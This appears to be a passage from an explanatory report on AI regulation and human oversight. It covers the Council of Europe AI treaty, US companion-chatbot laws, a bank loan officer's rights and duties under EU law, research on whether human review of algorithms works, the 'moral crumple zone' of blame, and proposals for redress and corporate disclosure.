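The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires states to adopt or maintain measures to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy". The treaty also calls for remedies and ways to contest decisions based on AI. It binds only states that ratify it, and takes effect three months after five states, including at least three Council of Europe members, have done so. States can choose how to deal with private companies, so people's protection will depend mostly on national law.

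Some American states regulate companion chatbots. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule on suicide and also requires operators to remind users they know to be children, every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue for at least $1,000.

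These laws mostly protect users' safety and their knowledge of what they are talking to. An early version of the California bill would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back, but legislators removed the ban. The reminders would have done little for most of the people Beacock and colleagues interviewed, who already knew they were using a chatbot.

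### A loan officer who nearly always agrees

Suppose a bank in the EU uses AI to recommend whether to grant personal loans. A loan officer makes the final decision and follows the recommendation 98% of the time. The AI recommends refusing one applicant, and she refuses him. The table shows what he could demand in December 2026. It includes rights under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most personal loans but not mortgages.

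| Rule | What the applicant can demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person's intervention, a chance to give his view, and a way to contest the refusal | Applies only if the decision was "solely" automated |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about how the system used his data | Applies to the same decisions as Article 22 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation, a chance to give his view, and a review by the bank | Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026 |
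| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies formally, but depends on postponed rules |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing directly | Begins on 2 December 2027, and exempts older systems |

The Consumer Credit Directive helps the refused applicant most, because he can use it whenever automated processing played a part in the assessment, without having to prove that the officer simply followed the automated recommendation. But it does not require a different officer to carry out the review, so the same one might look at the same recommendation and refuse him again.

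If the applicant needed to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, he would have to show that the officer's part in the decision was a formality. The SCHUFA ruling helps him if the recommendation came from an outside agency. If the bank built the system itself, he would have to persuade a court to extend the ruling's reasoning. The bank would point out that the officer had the authority to reject the recommendation.

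The officer's 98% agreement rate with the AI would not settle the matter, because what it means depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it errs in 5% of cases and she overrules it in only 2%, so she corrects at most two-fifths of its mistakes. If it is right 99% of the time, at least half of her overrides are wrong, and an officer who overruled it less often might do better. A court would learn more from how long she spends on each file, what she can see besides the recommendation, and what happens to her if she disagrees.

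These rules give the applicant no right to the loan, even if he would have repaid it. He also cannot use them to object to a lending policy he thinks is unfair if the bank applied it correctly, unless the policy amounts to unlawful discrimination. Nobody has to protect the officer's judgement either. Article 14 is meant to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a bank could comply with it even if its officers forgot how to assess a loan, as long as they could still oversee the system. For now, the bank's main duty to the officer under the AI Act is to support her AI literacy.

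### Whether required oversight works

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like Article 14 wrongly assume that people can oversee algorithms. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies that prescribed oversight and found that they made this assumption, although the evidence suggested that people could not do it. In the published version, Green (2022) argues that the policies therefore do harm by giving a "false sense of security" about using faulty algorithms and by letting vendors and public agencies avoid answering for the results. An agency that might have rejected a bad system can instead buy it and call it safe because a human reviewer has been added.

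He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that its use was appropriate and that evidence supported the proposed kind of human oversight. The agency could go ahead only if its case was then approved through a democratic public review. Walter (2023) made a similar demand in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, which he criticised for ignoring human error. Walter would use human overseers only in the kinds of cases where they have been shown to prevent harm.

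Later research partly supports Green. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions led them to treat racial groups more unequally, because they anchored on the number. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), now warns about flawed assumptions behind human oversight. Legislators have been slower to change their approach. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

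Other evidence suggests that Green's conclusion is too general. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured how fairly recruiters and an AI treated men and women, with higher scores for fairer shortlists. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. When recruiters chose from those recommendations, the score rose to 0.791. Recruiters who searched by hand without recommendations scored 0.813, and shortlists were fairest when recruiters went through the AI's suggestions and then searched by hand. Oversight therefore removed some of the AI's bias, unlike in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. However, the recruiters who searched after seeing the suggestions did some of the work themselves, which is more than many overseers do.

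People don't always defer to automated recommendations, either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. Whether that was good depends on whether the judges made better decisions than the tool.

A defender of oversight could add that a reviewer does more than catch errors. The loan applicant may have a gap in his income because he was caring for his mother, and an officer can hear this and act on it even if the system has nowhere to record it. Green's alternative also has difficulties. An agency may not be able to test whether oversight works until people are using the system. The proposal was also meant for governments, and no public body votes on which software a private bank may buy. His demand for evidence is still a good one, and a regulator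 could apply it to banks by asking them to test whether their officers catch known mistakes before relying on their review as a safeguard.

Even then, the regulator would have to decide what counts as a mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether an overseer's decision was biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, the maker of a system may define fairness with a statistic, while the overseer has to protect applicants' rights under discrimination law, which courts have applied case by case. An overseer could therefore be right to reject a recommendation that was fair by the maker's standard.

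### Who gets the blame

Oversight rules may also make overseers responsible for failures they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Hattab also uses two of Elish's examples, Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447.

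In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

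The AI Act does not itself do this to overseers. Its duties and fines fall mainly on the companies that make and use AI, so a regulator would pursue the bank, not the loan officer. Her employer could still blame her, just as the recruiter's employer could blame the recruiter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a fairer test, which assigns responsibility to someone who understood how the system behaved and could influence it. The loan officer might meet neither condition, while the managers who chose the system and set her targets might meet both.

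### Redress and disclosure

Some proposals would strengthen the rights of the people an AI system affects, who bear the harm when an overseer fails. In *Enhancing Human Agency through Redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), Fanni and colleagues argue that users lack ways to contest faulty AI systems and have the results corrected. They want users to have a right to contest or correct an AI-enabled decision quickly, which they see as part of what they call active human agency. Their concerns include patients who use healthcare chatbots, few of whom would know where to complain about bad advice.

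Redress suits someone like the loan applicant, who cannot direct the bank's software while it runs. A quick appeal to someone with the power to reverse the refusal would give him some influence over the outcome. If the bank has to record appeals and review them together, they can also reveal a pattern, as meetings of Therac-25 users did.

But people can only complain if they know something has gone wrong. The loan applicant knows he was refused, whereas someone whose views have shifted over a year of talking to a chatbot may not have noticed. Compensation is also hard to get for many of these harms. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a refused loan.

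Saeri and colleagues found that hardly any large company publicly acknowledges loss of agency as a risk, and they propose standard disclosure. Every large company would report on a few common risks. It would also report on others if experts judged its sector vulnerable to them, or if its role in developing or using AI made it responsible for them. The experts they consulted judged finance to be among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks in general, so a bank might well have to report on loss of agency. Companies would also have to state which safeguard addresses which risk. The voluntary reporting framework from the G7's Hiroshima process does not require this, even in its May 2026 version.

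They take encouragement from climate reporting. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But emissions can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, while agency has no standard unit. A bank could acknowledge the risk to agency, name human review as its safeguard and change nothing. Its report would be more useful if the bank also had to state how many recommendations each officer reviews in an hour, how often officers overrule them, and how many planted mistakes they catch.
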